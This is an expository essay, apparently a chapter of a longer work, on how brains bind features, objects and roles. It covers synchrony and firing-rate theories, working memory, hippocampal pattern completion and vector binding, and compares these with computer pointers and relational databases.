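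A more direct test used monkeys that had learned to trace curves mentally. Each monkey looked at a small point on a screen showing two curves, only one of which touched the point. It then had to move its eyes to the circle at the far end of that curve, so it had to group the curve's segments and keep them apart from those of the other. If synchrony grouped the segments, V1 neurons responding to the same curve should have been more synchronized than neurons responding to different curves. Roelfsema and colleagues found no such difference. The correlations were around 0.01 in both cases, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The coincident firing was also spread over about 100 milliseconds, much too loosely for a gamma rhythm, and one of the three monkeys showed no synchrony.

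Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested whether synchrony makes spikes more effective. They used light to activate V1 neurons in mice, with either a strong 3-millisecond pulse or a weaker 100-millisecond pulse that produced the same number of spikes. The mice detected both equally well, and pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference. This counts against the assumption that neurons respond better to synchronous input, but the mice only had to detect the activity in V1. They didn't have to tell which spikes belonged together, which is what synchrony is supposed to make possible.

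### What defenders of synchrony reply

Critics have noted that gamma rhythms depend heavily on what is in view. Gratings and red surfaces produce strong rhythms, while many other images do not. Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* that this dependence makes synchrony useful. Two connected oscillators synchronise if their connection is strong enough to overcome the difference in their natural frequencies. In V1, higher contrast produces a faster rhythm, and nearby neurons are more strongly connected. Synchrony should therefore join neighbouring parts of an image that have similar contrast and leave the rest separate.

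They tested this on eight people, who had to say whether a rectangle hidden in a field of small striped rings was upright or lying on its side. The rings inside the rectangle varied less in contrast than those outside it. The experimenters changed how much the contrast varied within the rectangle and how far apart the rings were, and ran 750 trials in each daily session. Each standard deviation of added contrast variation reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 44 percent, and each standard deviation of added spacing reduced them by 23 percent. In a computer model of V1 oscillators, each standard deviation of added synchrony was associated with more than double the odds of a correct answer from the participants. The model also predicted how much participants improved with practice.

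The experiment weakens the argument that synchrony is too variable to group anything. But the experimenters did not record from anyone's brain, and many theories would predict that a rectangle is harder to see when its elements are more varied and more widely spaced. Synchrony predicted accuracy better than firing rates did, but both quantities came from the same model, which treats a group's rhythm as its firing rate and leaves out attention. Two similar curves side by side are also still a problem, because this mechanism would tend to synchronize neurons across both of them.

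Synchrony may have a function other than binding. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* proposes that neurons fire together when a stimulus is familiar or well organized, so that synchrony indicates how probable the stimulus is. According to another theory, synchrony lets brain areas communicate. Markus Siegel and colleagues found a hint of separate timing when monkeys remembered two items. Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried the most information about each item at points in the gamma cycle about 5 milliseconds apart. But the information was only about 7 percent more accurate at the best point than at the worst, and the researchers could read out both items throughout the cycle.

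### Firing faster

Roelfsema favours an alternative, binding by firing-rate enhancement. It starts with the forward sweep, in which each neuron responds to its own feature. Attention then selects, for example, a location or one end of a curve, and the neurons that represent it fire faster. Recurrent connections, which run sideways within an area and back from later areas to earlier ones, spread this increase to neurons whose features touch, line up with or share a colour with those already selected. Neurons in other areas that represent the object's shape and category also fire faster. Suppose that the neurons for red, blue, cup and book all begin at 20 spikes a second. If those for red and cup rise to 30, the increase signals to the rest of the brain that these two belong together.

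A 2026 review, *Visual attention*, describes how a single neuron in area V4 responds when two objects fall within its part of the visual field. When a monkey is searching for one of them, the neuron responds as if that object were the only one there. Neurons further along then receive a signal that is no longer a mixture of the two.

Firing rates also depend on contrast, so a neuron might be firing fast because of attention or just because the object has high contrast. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some V1 neurons and hardly affects others. The less affected neurons indicate how strong the contrast is, and comparing the two groups shows how much attention has added to the firing rate. Researchers could recover both contrast and attention when they analysed many neurons together.

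Firing rates, unlike synchrony, distinguish the two curves in the curve-tracing task. V1 neurons respond alike to both curves at first, and then those responding to the target curve become more active. In one set of recordings, this increase came after about 113 milliseconds near the start of the curve and about 240 milliseconds near its end. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) describes what happened when researchers also brought the two curves close together at one point. The narrow gap delayed the increase, but only for the part of the curve beyond it. This pattern looks like activity travelling along the curve, and a general rise in alertness would not produce it.

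This order of events still doesn't prove that the extra firing helps the animal see the object. Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice* by examining the late phase of V1 activity, when neurons respond more strongly to a figure than to its background. The mice had to find a patterned figure on a patterned background and lick a spout on the matching side. As *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* explains, the image inside the region that each recorded neuron responded to was identical whether it belonged to the figure or to the background. Any difference in firing therefore had to come from the image outside that region.

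Roelfsema, who took part in the work, reports that mice were nearly blind when the experimenters used light to block the whole response in V1. When the experimenters waited until just after the forward sweep to silence V1, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background, but they could no longer separate a patterned figure from a patterned background. Late activity in V1 is therefore necessary for the harder task. However, silencing removes both the rate and the timing of the spikes, so the experiment does not show whether the task depends on rate, timing or both.

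How far the finding applies to people is also uncertain. A press release carried by Medical Xpress (2021) called the visual systems of mice and humans "very comparable". But *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* found that mice were very poor at separating a figure from a background moving in the opposite direction. The mice memorized particular textures instead, whereas humans, macaques and mouse lemurs could do the task with any texture.

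Experiments on monkeys provide good evidence for one part of the mechanism, the feedback that the firing-rate theory requires. *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation* describes an experiment that switched off the connections from V4 back to V1 while monkeys attended to a place. V1 neurons then responded less strongly, and the population encoded the stimulus less accurately. *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes* (2025) reports that feedback was crucial for several kinds of figure-ground perception, with some signals strengthening activity and others suppressing it. Defenders of synchrony can accept this evidence too, since feedback could also adjust the timing of spikes.

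Recordings published in 2026 complicate the theory. In *Neural computations in the foveal and peripheral visual fields during active search*, monkeys looked for targets among distractors. Neurons in V4, the inferotemporal cortex and the prefrontal cortex responded differently to the same stimulus depending on whether it was a target. Relevance to the task thus affected firing in several areas at once, which fits the theory. But it did so even when the monkey was about to look somewhere else. A changed firing rate can therefore mark a stimulus as relevant when the monkey has not selected it to look at, so the change alone does not show that the brain has bound an object's features.

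### How fast does grouping spread?

If enhanced firing has to spread through an object, people should take longer to judge that two points belong to it when the firing has further to spread. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema tested this in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (2016). They showed people two adjoining shapes and asked whether two dots were on the same one. They compared several models of the response times, including one in which the time depended on the length of the shortest path between the dots inside the shape. In their own "growth-cone" model, grouping spreads quickly through wide regions and slowly through narrow ones.

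The growth-cone model works like getting from one dot to the other by laying circles end to end inside the shape, each as large as the outline allows. A thin neck needs more circles than a broad body. Neurons in later visual areas respond to larger regions, so they could carry the enhancement across the body in a few steps. In the neck, their regions would extend past the edges, so neurons in earlier areas would have to take over with shorter steps.

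For scrambled cartoons, which people could not easily recognize, the growth-cone model's predictions correlated with reaction times at r = 0.76, explaining 58 percent of the variation between dot positions. The correlation for the shortest-path model was only 0.36. Each additional circle added about 24 milliseconds to the reaction time. For recognizable outlines, the growth-cone model explained 41 percent of the variation, still more than the other models. For detailed cartoons and colour photographs, it was no better than the others. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the lines and colours inside the objects affected the speed, which their model did not take into account. Recognizing an animal might also let the brain connect its head and tail without working through everything between them. In either case, the evidence for gradual spreading is strongest for unfamiliar shapes and weakest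 for the pictures that most resemble ordinary vision.

Mollard and colleagues showed that a fairly simple network can learn to group in this way. They first trained one set of units to detect whether a region contained parts of only one object. A second set then learned to spread enhanced activity through those regions, guided only by a reward for each correct choice. After training on short curves, the network could trace long curves and fill in whole shapes, and it predicted human reaction times and the spread of activity in monkeys. The network computes the grouping as well as signalling it, which answers one of Shadlen and Movshon's complaints about synchrony.

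### One object or several at once?

Synchrony and firing rates differ in how many objects they could bind at a time. With synchrony, each object's group of neurons fires at its own moment in the cycle. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and each group needs 5 milliseconds to itself, up to five objects could stay bound from one cycle to the next. Jaswal doubts that a brain as noisy as ours could keep the groups apart so precisely.

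If higher firing rates mark the features that belong together, each neuron is either enhanced or not. If the neurons for "red", "cup", "blue" and "book" all fired faster at once, it would again be unclear which object was red and which was blue. In principle, the brain could use several levels, such as 40 spikes a second for the cup, 30 for the book and 20 for everything else. But Roelfsema finds it hard to see how other neurons could respond to the middle level and not to the one above it. He therefore thinks that only one flexible group can exist at a time, alongside any number of fixed combinations.

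Behavioural evidence seems to support him. When Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema gave people several curves to trace, people traced the curves one at a time. People also struggle to respond to two stimuli in quick succession. Early sensory processing of both can run in parallel, but later stages of processing the second have to wait for the first. This delay is weaker evidence than the curve tracing, because it might come from choosing a response rather than from binding.

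Enhanced firing in one group of neurons still provides a good deal of information. If the only objects are a cup and a book, and red goes with the cup, then blue must go with the book. With more objects, the brain can work out the remaining pairings by shifting the enhanced firing to another object, but only if it retains the first pairing after the shift.

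## How are objects, places and roles joined into scenes and memories?

Once the brain has joined the red to the cup, it has to keep representing the cup while attention moves to the book. It also has to represent how the objects in the scene are related, and store enough of this for the person to say a minute later where the cup was.

### Holding several objects in mind

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds after its source is gone. In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel tested whether it holds whole objects or separate features. They showed people coloured squares for a tenth of a second, blanked the screen for just under a second, then showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed, and asked whether anything was different. People were almost always right with up to three squares and did steadily worse with more, suggesting a capacity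 of about four.

Luck and Vogel then used bars that differed in both colour and orientation. People did as well when watching for a change in either feature as when watching for only one. Performance hardly dropped even with four features per object. Sixteen features seemed as easy to hold as four, provided they belonged to four objects, so Luck and Vogel concluded that working memory stores bound objects.

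Separate stores for colour and orientation could produce the same result. If each has room for four features, together they can hold the colours and orientations of four bars without any record of which colour went with which orientation. Squares with two colours each are a better test because both colours would need space in the same store. Luck and Vogel found that two-coloured squares were as easy to remember as single-coloured ones, but when Wheeler and Treisman repeated the test in 2002, performance depended on the number of colours, not the number of squares.

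Wheeler and Treisman also tested memory for the pairings directly. On some trials two objects exchanged a feature, so a red square and a blue circle might come back as a blue square and a red circle. Someone who remembered only a list of the features could not notice this change. People were worse at noticing exchanges than new features when the second display contained all the objects, but not when it contained only one. Wheeler and Treisman proposed that the features sit in separate stores, that attention maintains the links between them, and that a full display disrupts those links. Later work gave less support to the proposed role of attention. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch reported in 2006 that a distracting task such as counting backwards harmed memory for pairings about as much as memory for single features.

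In 2009, Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain showed people up to six coloured squares. After a pause, a marker showed where one square had been, and people picked its colour from a wheel of hues. Their answers clustered around the right colour, but also around the colours of the other squares, whereas random guesses would have spread evenly over the wheel. In these "swap errors", people had remembered a colour but assigned it to the wrong place. Swap errors became more common as the number of squares rose.

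Schneegans and Bays found in 2017 that people were more likely to confuse items that were similar in the feature used as the cue, such as two neighbours when the cue was a location. This suggests faulty binding rather than guessing, because someone who had forgotten the right colour and guessed another one they remembered should be equally likely to pick the colour of any other item.

The swap errors also suggest that the brain ties colour and orientation each to location, but not directly to each other. In 2011, Bays, Wu and Husain cued a location and asked for the colour and orientation of the item there. People could get one right and swap the other, which makes sense if they use the location to retrieve each feature separately. When Schneegans and Bays cued a colour and asked for location and orientation, swaps in the two answers tended to occur together. This makes sense if people have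 to find the location before they can retrieve the orientation, because a wrong location then leads to the wrong orientation.

So people seem to hold something between a set of fully bound objects and a list of separate features. As the load grows, a person can forget which features go together but still remember the features, which means a brain can move by degrees from a scene towards a list. The person's goal also matters. Jaswal concludes from the debate over objects and features that the brain starts with a bundle of all an object's features, then gradually binds the relevant ones together and inhibits the others.

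People can also use words to remember pairings. *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, by Cer and O'Reilly, describes a task in which people watched a series of coloured letters and responded only to a red X or a green Y. Later the targets changed to a green X and a red Y. Repeating the word "the" throughout made people much worse at this task. Tapping a foot did not, although it was just as disruptive in a different visual task. Many people had apparently been saying the pairings to themselves. Cer and O'Reilly assign this temporary binding to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which can keep information active after the stimulus has gone and replace it quickly when the task changes.

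### One changing scene

Shared locations can put a cup and a book in one frame. But a scene also includes sounds, meanings and recent memories, which depend on widely separated parts of the brain. Edelman thought these were joined by reentry, his name for signals running back and forth between areas. In *Reentry*, Edelman and Gally (2013) describe groups of excitatory neurons in different areas stimulating each other at the same time. They distinguish this from engineering feedback, as in a thermostat, where a signal returns along a fixed path to correct an error. Reentrant signals run along many paths at once, and the brain learns from experience what they mean.

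In Edelman's account, the brain's maps of colour, shape and location all become active when the cup and book come into view, and the activity in each map affects the others. Patterns that support one another grow stronger, while inhibition suppresses conflicting ones, until one overall pattern dominates. No further area has to collect the results. In a 2003 passage quoted on Closer To Truth's *Edelman’s Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, Edelman offered this as a solution to the binding problem, which he took to be how separate areas correlate their activities without "an executive program or superordinate map".

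In 1998, Edelman and Giulio Tononi, who later created integrated information theory, added the dynamic core hypothesis. *Consciousness and complexity*, a later review, explains that they started from the observations that each conscious scene is unified and that each differs from a huge number of others the person might have had. They inferred that the neurons behind a scene must have two matching properties, which *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness* describes. The neurons must interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area. They must also be able to produce many different patterns of activity.

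The dynamic core is whichever cluster of neurons meets these conditions at a given moment. According to *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics*, it forms over a few hundred milliseconds and has no fixed location. A neuron may belong to the core, contributing to what the person is conscious of, and then drop out a moment later while still firing at the same rate. The scene changes as the core moves from one pattern to the next.

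The second condition is there because strong interaction can also make a system less varied. Edelman and Gally give the example of propofol, an anaesthetic that makes slow electrical waves in the cortex and thalamus highly synchronous. One explanation of why people then lose consciousness is that too much of the brain is doing the same thing.

In *Biology of consciousness*, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) cite an experiment on binocular rivalry as evidence for the core. The experimenters showed each eye a different image, each fluctuating at its own frequency, so that they could identify the brain's response to each image in magnetic recordings from around the head. People saw only one image at a time, and the image they saw switched every few seconds. While they were conscious of an image, activity at its frequency became more coherent between distant parts of the cortex.

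Both images were there all along, so the extra coherence didn't come from a change in what reached the eyes. It could still reflect attention to the dominant image, and Edelman and colleagues only presume that reentry produced it. Rivalry is also an odd model for a composite scene, since the brain is failing to combine what the two eyes receive. The anatomical evidence is incomplete too, because brain scans can show a bundle of fibres between two areas but not which way the signals travel. In the few cases where researchers have traced the fibres, most but not all of the bundles ran in both directions.

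A larger gap concerns what the core represents. The hypothesis describes the core's causal integration, meaning how strongly its neurons interact and how many patterns they can form. It doesn't specify how the pattern for a cup to the left of a book would differ from the pattern for a cup to the right. Edelman and colleagues accept that a measure of integration can't account for conscious experience by itself, and they count the fact that conscious states are about something among the things still to be explained.

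### Storing a scene and getting it back

A dynamic core exists only while its neurons keep exchanging signals. Binding by synchrony has the same limitation, as Cer and O'Reilly point out, because once the objects disappear and the firing stops, no trace of the pairing remains. Remembering the scene the next day requires the synapses to change after a single viewing.

Cer and O'Reilly attribute this binding to the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is critical for memories of particular events. It uses a sparse code, in which few neurons are active at once. The share ranges from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent in different parts of the hippocampus, compared with 15 to 25 percent in the cortex. A hippocampal neuron therefore responds to a specific combination of many features across the cortex, such as this cup on this table at this breakfast.

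Sparse codes rarely overlap by accident. If two unrelated events each activate 20 percent of a group of neurons, about 20 percent of the neurons active in one will also be active in the other. If each activates 1 percent, the overlap falls to about 1 percent. Synapses can then change quickly to store new memories without damaging old ones. But because similar events get quite different codes, the hippocampus is poor at learning what they have in common. In Cer and O'Reilly's model, the cortex learns this slowly, with neurons that respond to small combinations of features found in many events.

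To store an event, the model quickly strengthens the connections between the active cortical neurons and the few active hippocampal ones. Later, part of the cortical pattern is enough to reactivate the hippocampal neurons, which reactivate the rest of the cortical pattern. This is called pattern completion. In Cer and O'Reilly's example, someone passes a grocery shop on the way home and remembers having run out of milk earlier in the day.

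In one experiment, pattern completion led rats to make a mistake. Experimenters repeatedly carried the rats in a black ice bucket to one environment, where nothing bad happened. They then carried them in the same bucket to a second environment and shocked them. The next day, they took the rats to one of the two environments in a different container. The rats froze in fear in the first environment, where they had never been shocked, but not in the second.

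Cer and O'Reilly propose that the rats had bound the bucket and the first environment into one memory. The bucket then brought back that memory just before the shock, so the rats associated the shock with the place they remembered instead of the place they were in. The rats travelled in something else on the final day, so fear of the bucket itself wouldn't explain the result. Rats with damage to the hippocampus did not freeze in the first environment, which supports the explanation.

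The restored pattern becomes active in the cortex, but the hippocampus can't keep it active unless the cue continues. The hippocampus may therefore matter more for recovering scenes than for experiencing them, and people who lose it remain conscious.

### Who does what to whom

Pattern completion restores what the cortex represented, so it can't add a distinction that the cortical pattern lacked. If the cortex represents "a dog chases a cat" only by activating "dog", "cat" and "chases" together, the memory will not specify which animal chased the other.

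In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a general method for binding things to roles, using the tensor product. Each item and each role is a vector, a list of numbers that could be the firing rates of a set of neurons. Let dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), and let the roles be chaser = (1, 0) and chased = (0, 1). Adding dog to cat gives (1, 1), whichever animal is chasing the other. Adding the two role vectors as well doesn't help, because the total is (2, 2) in both cases.

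The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the item by every number in the role. Two vectors of two numbers each give a two-by-two grid. In the table, a slash separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

| | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the items | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Chaser's product | dog ⊗ chaser = (1, 0 / 0, 0) | cat ⊗ chaser = (0, 0 / 1, 0) |
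| Chased animal's product | cat ⊗ chased = (0, 0 / 0, 1) | dog ⊗ chased = (0, 1 / 0, 0) |
| Sum of the products | (1, 0 / 0, 1) | (0, 1 / 1, 0) |

The two sums of products differ, so the rest of the system can use them to tell who is chasing whom. To find the chaser, it multiplies each row of the grid by the chaser vector, number by number, and adds up that row's results. For "dog chases cat", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for the dog. The same operation on the other grid gives (0, 1), the cat. The method also works when each item and role is a pattern spread over many neurons, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

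The size of these products is a problem. If each item and each role is represented by 500 numbers, the product of one item and one role contains 250,000. To represent "Mary saw the dog chase the cat", the system has to bind the whole chase to the role of what Mary saw, which multiplies the size by another 500 and gives 125 million numbers.

Circular convolution, written ⊛, avoids this growth. Tony Plate proposed using it for binding in the 1990s. It makes the same multiplications as the tensor product but then adds the results together in groups, so that the output is as long as each input. For vectors of two numbers, the rule is:

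(a, b) ⊛ (c, d) = (ac + bd, ad + bc)

The two additions run along the diagonals of the grid. "Dog chases cat" becomes (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), and "cat chases dog" becomes (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 2). The sentences still differ, and each takes two numbers instead of four.

However, the compression loses information. Dog ⊛ chaser and cat ⊛ chased both give (1, 0), so this vector alone could mean that the dog is chasing something or that something is chasing the cat. Such accidental matches are very unlikely when the vectors have hundreds of numbers. But even with vectors that long, retrieval gives only an approximate answer, so the system has to compare it with the stored items and choose the closest.

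Because the length stays fixed, one bound pattern can become part of another. *What's on the Inside Counts* gives an example from the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith. One vector represents how a robin appears to the senses by combining its look, sound and feel, each bound to a label for its sense. A second vector, for "robin", then binds that whole percept to one role, "bird" to the role of what kind of thing it is, and "spring" to the role of what it indicates. Eliasmith calls such compressed vectors semantic pointers. *From Something Old to Something New* repeats two comparisons by the philosopher Paul Thagard. A pointer is like a street address, which is much shorter than a description of the house, and convolution weaves representations together like strands of hair in a braid that one can later undo. Undoing a convolution, however, recovers only blurred versions of the original representations.

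Whether neurons perform either operation is a separate question. Müller, Legenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of binding capabilities in generic spiking neural networks*, cite a brain-imaging study by Frankland and Greene that found separate patches of the left temporal cortex for the one who acts and the one acted upon. Frankland and Greene could tell who filled each role from the activity in its patch. This arrangement resembles the grids above, where the first column belongs to the chaser and the second to the chased. It fits circular convolution less well, because convolution mixes all the roles in the same set of numbers. Müller and colleagues object that many models of role binding need specially constructed circuits, and report that binding can emerge in a generic network of spiking neurons.

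Cer and O'Reilly likewise argue that a network can learn to bind without built-in multiplication. One of their networks received two objects on a four-by-four grid and learned to report what was at a given position, where a given object was, and whether the other object was to the left, right, above or below. It often succeeded with familiar objects in new positions. Another network received sentences one word at a time and had to repeat them or switch them between active and passive. After training on 6.1 percent of the possible cases, it scored 84.2 percent on new ones. This second result is weaker evidence of role binding than it may appear, because the network could convert the sentences by tracking word order, without representing who did what to whom.

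### Bound patterns in competition

Thagard and Terrence Stewart used semantic pointers in a theory of consciousness in 2014. As Closer To Truth's *Thagard’s Neural Representation, Binding, Coherence, Competition* describes the theory, populations of neurons represent things by their patterns of firing. The brain binds these patterns into semantic pointers, which compete to represent whatever matters most to the organism at the time. A pointer contributes to consciousness only if it becomes active enough and outcompetes the others.

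A pain in the foot, for example, might consist of signals from the injured tissue, changes in the body, fear, the person's situation, and the thought that the foot may be broken. Binding these into one pointer is supposed to explain why the person has a single experience, and the particular mixture is supposed to explain why it feels different from, say, hunger. If a car comes round the corner, the pointer for the car wins the competition and the pain briefly fades from consciousness.

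Thagard and Stewart used computer simulations of neural networks to model the start and end of consciousness, shifts from one content to another, differences in the quality of experiences, unity and its breakdown, and the storage and retrieval of experiences. They argued that their simulations explained more than integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with an abstract quantity and doesn't specify what the neurons do.

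The simulations show that binding and competition can work together in one network, and that the network's states can change in ways that parallel changes in experience. The semantic pointer account is more specific than the dynamic core hypothesis, because a semantic pointer has parts that the network can recover, and its structure determines what it represents. But the simulations establish only the parallel with experience. Inferring an experience from a pointer that wins the competition requires assuming the theory that the simulations were meant to support.

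According to *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, experience arises when the brain unpacks a compressed representation into detailed sensory content. Thagard and Stewart instead attribute experience to the whole arrangement of representations, pointers and competition. Building a network that does all these things doesn't show which of them matters for experience. Eliasmith also warns in *Biological cognition* that no single experiment or small set of experiments can test the underlying architecture, and that it gains or loses credibility with the success of the models people build on it.

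The simulations also raise a problem for the theory. They contained representation, binding and competition, so if these are sufficient for consciousness, the simulations should have been slightly conscious. Thagard has since added coherence among representations as a fourth mechanism. He holds that no current computer is conscious, although he thinks generative AI models have mechanisms similar enough to ours that they might allow some degree of consciousness. A defender could reply that a simulated neuron is not a real neuron. In that case the physical neurons would matter as well as the binding, and the theory would need to explain why.

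## Is computer memory a list of unconnected items?

Remembering a red cup to the left of a blue book means remembering which colour belongs to which object and how the objects are arranged. Computers also have to keep track of how items are related, such as customers, orders and prices, and they do this by giving every location in memory a number.

### Addresses and pointers

A memory cell holds one bit, a 0 or a 1, often as the presence or absence of a small electric charge. Groups of cells form locations, each with a numbered address. To read from memory, the processor sends an address and receives the bits at that location. *An entropic associative memory* describes the locations as place-holders for strings of symbols and calls this kind of retrieval "reproductive rather than constructive".

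A row of numbered locations is only a list, but programs can build structure into it. They can store related items at neighbouring addresses to form a record. They can also store one record's address inside another record, and this stored address is called a pointer.

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 10 | cup |
| 11 | red |
| 12 | 20 |
| 20 | book |
| 21 | blue |
| 22 | 0 |

Suppose a program treats each group of three locations as a record of an object, its colour, and the address of the object to its right, or 0 if there is none. The table then represents a red cup to the left of a blue book. Exchanging the contents of addresses 11 and 21 gives a blue cup and a red book. Both cases have the same features, but the memory differs, so the program has the one bit that a list of features would leave out, which specifies which colour belongs to which object. Changing address 12 to 0 and address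 22 to 10 puts the book on the left.

Even the photographs on Koch's hard disk depended on links of this kind. A disk often stores a file in scattered pieces, and the file system records their locations and order.

### The family photographs in three tables

Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the relational database in 1970. It stores information in tables and links rows in different tables by giving them the same number. Three small tables can supply most of the links that Koch found missing between the pictures of his daughter. In this example, she is called Anna, and the tables also include a boy called Ben.

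**Photos**

| Photo | Taken |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2006 |
| 2 | 1987 |
| 3 | 1999 |
| 4 | 1997 |

**People**

| Person | Name | Born |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 1985 |
| 2 | Ben | 1990 |

**Appearances**

| Photo | Person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |

This query, in the standard database language SQL, finds Anna's pictures in order of age:

```
SELECT Photos.photo, Photos.taken - People.born AS age
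FROM People
JOIN Appearances ON Appearances.person = People.person
JOIN Photos ON Photos.photo = Appearances.photo
WHERE People.name = 'Anna'
ORDER BY age;
```

The database finds Anna's row in People, which gives her number, 1. It finds three rows with that number in Appearances, for photos 1, 2 and 3. It then looks up the year of each photo, subtracts Anna's birth year, and sorts the results. The output is photo 2 at age 2, photo 3 at age 14 and photo 1 at age 21, though she would be a year younger in any photo taken before her birthday that year. None of the tables contains this sequence, so the database has done more than reproduce a stored record.

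The Appearances table binds people to photos. Without it, the database would have only a list of photos and a list of people, which would leave 8 bits of uncertainty about who is in which photo. Four photos and two people make eight possible pairs, and each pair may or may not occur, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the table.

A table can also bind things to roles. To record that Anna is the owner's daughter, the database needs another table with one column for parents and one for children. Swapping their ID numbers between the columns would record Anna as the owner's mother.

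People can fill in the Appearances table by hand, but photo software now fills in most of it. Apple says its Photos app uses one neural network to find the faces and upper bodies in each picture. Two others convert each face and each upper body into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. The software then groups similar embeddings without information about who the people are.

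The software first joins only very close matches, and it compares upper bodies only between pictures from the same occasion, when people are probably wearing the same clothes. It then uses faces alone to join these small groups into larger ones. This usually happens overnight while the phone is charging. The user can add names afterwards. The software also builds a network of linked facts about people, places, trips and events.

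Apple does not report how well the software recognizes one person from toddler to adult, which was Koch's example. The user would also have to tell the software that Anna is his daughter. But the software finds many of the links between photographs by itself, so it is wrong to say that computer memory in general holds unconnected items.

### Structured symbols and sets of nodes

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared two theories of the mind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. In the theory they called Classical, the mind works on structured symbols, as an ordinary computer does. In connectionism, the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. They argued that the computer has structured contents and the network does not, which reverses the usual contrast between brains and computers.

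They illustrated this with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it has written one of the form "P and Q", it also writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for any other pair. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only there for the reader, and the network would behave the same way with different ones. No part of the "A and B" node represents A.

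The lack of parts creates ambiguity when several nodes are active together. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by activating nodes for John as agent, Bill as agent, loving, hating, Mary as patient and Sally as patient. (The patient is the person loved or hated.) The same six nodes would be active for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". John could go with either verb and either woman, leaving the rest for Bill, so the nodes fit four situations.

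More specific nodes would help, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary. But Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that the network would then need about as many nodes as a language has sentences. Connections between the nodes wouldn't help, because a connection only means that one node sends activation to another. It isn't a "generalized pointer" that a program can interpret in different ways.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network of this kind treats its representations as a list, and that "lists, qua lists, have no structure". They thought this made a false prediction about people, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts have the same parts, but a network could easily have a node for only one of the thoughts.

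The argument works against networks in which each active node only indicates that something is present, but it doesn't show that brains are such networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a Classical machine and thought the brain might do so. Smolensky's tensor products, published two years later, also give different patterns of activity for "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog".

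But the argument does show that causal connections between representations are not enough to link their contents. The nodes in Fodor and Pylyshyn's network affect one another, but it is still unclear who loves whom. This is a problem for Koch's suggestion that his memories have meaning because they are heavily cross-linked. A link between "Anna" and "me" could equally mean that she is my daughter, my neighbour or my dentist.

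Evans and Collins describe the same difficulty in *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013). Computer scientists often represent knowledge as a network of ideas whose links have different types, such as "is a kind of" or "is in", but synapses are "essentially untyped links". If a brain linked mother, father and child with untyped links, the links would not distinguish the mother's relation to the father from her relation to the child.

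They propose adding nodes for the relationships themselves. To represent a flower in a garden, the network would have a node for this particular instance of "is in", linked to the flower, the garden and a general "is in" node. Extra nodes would show, where needed, which thing is inside the other. Each row of the Appearances table similarly connects one photo with one person. The proposal shows how a brain could represent relationships with plain synapses, though this would take many more nodes, but it isn't evidence that brains do so.

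### What does a stored link do?

A defender of Koch could accept that databases have links but reply that the links are inert. The number 20 stored at address 12 is a pointer only because a program uses it as one, and another program might use it as a price. Until a program reads the number, it has no effect on the record at address 20 or on anything else.

Fodor and Pylyshyn quote a version of this objection from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and the philosopher Gary Hatfield, who wrote that an entry in computer memory "just sits there" until the processor operates on it. In their example, imagining the letter A over and over makes it harder to imagine an A but not a B. If a separate processor did all the work, they argued, its fatigue should make every letter harder to imagine. They compared the mental image to invisible ink, which fades on its own.

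Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that any symbol in a brain would be made of living tissue, and so would have some activity of its own. Fatigue might come from the tissue rather than from how the mind organizes its symbols. An engineer could also write a program that made records harder to retrieve with repeated use. The example shows that human memory differs from an ordinary memory chip, but the difference has little to do with whether the contents are linked.

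Most human memories also stay inactive until something retrieves them. Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, note that knowledge stored in a network's connections affects behaviour only by helping to produce patterns of firing. Other systems apparently can't access it directly. They suggest that this is why people speak their native language fluently but can hardly state its grammatical rules. They propose that a representation must be active to become conscious, though activity isn't enough. If so, while Koch was thinking about something else, his thousands of cross-linked memories were no more conscious than his photographs.

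Still, a computer's processor fetches a number from memory and works on it elsewhere, whereas a synapse changes the signals that pass through it, so the brain doesn't need a separate program to read its synapses. But a synapse with no signals passing through it has as little effect as an unread memory cell.

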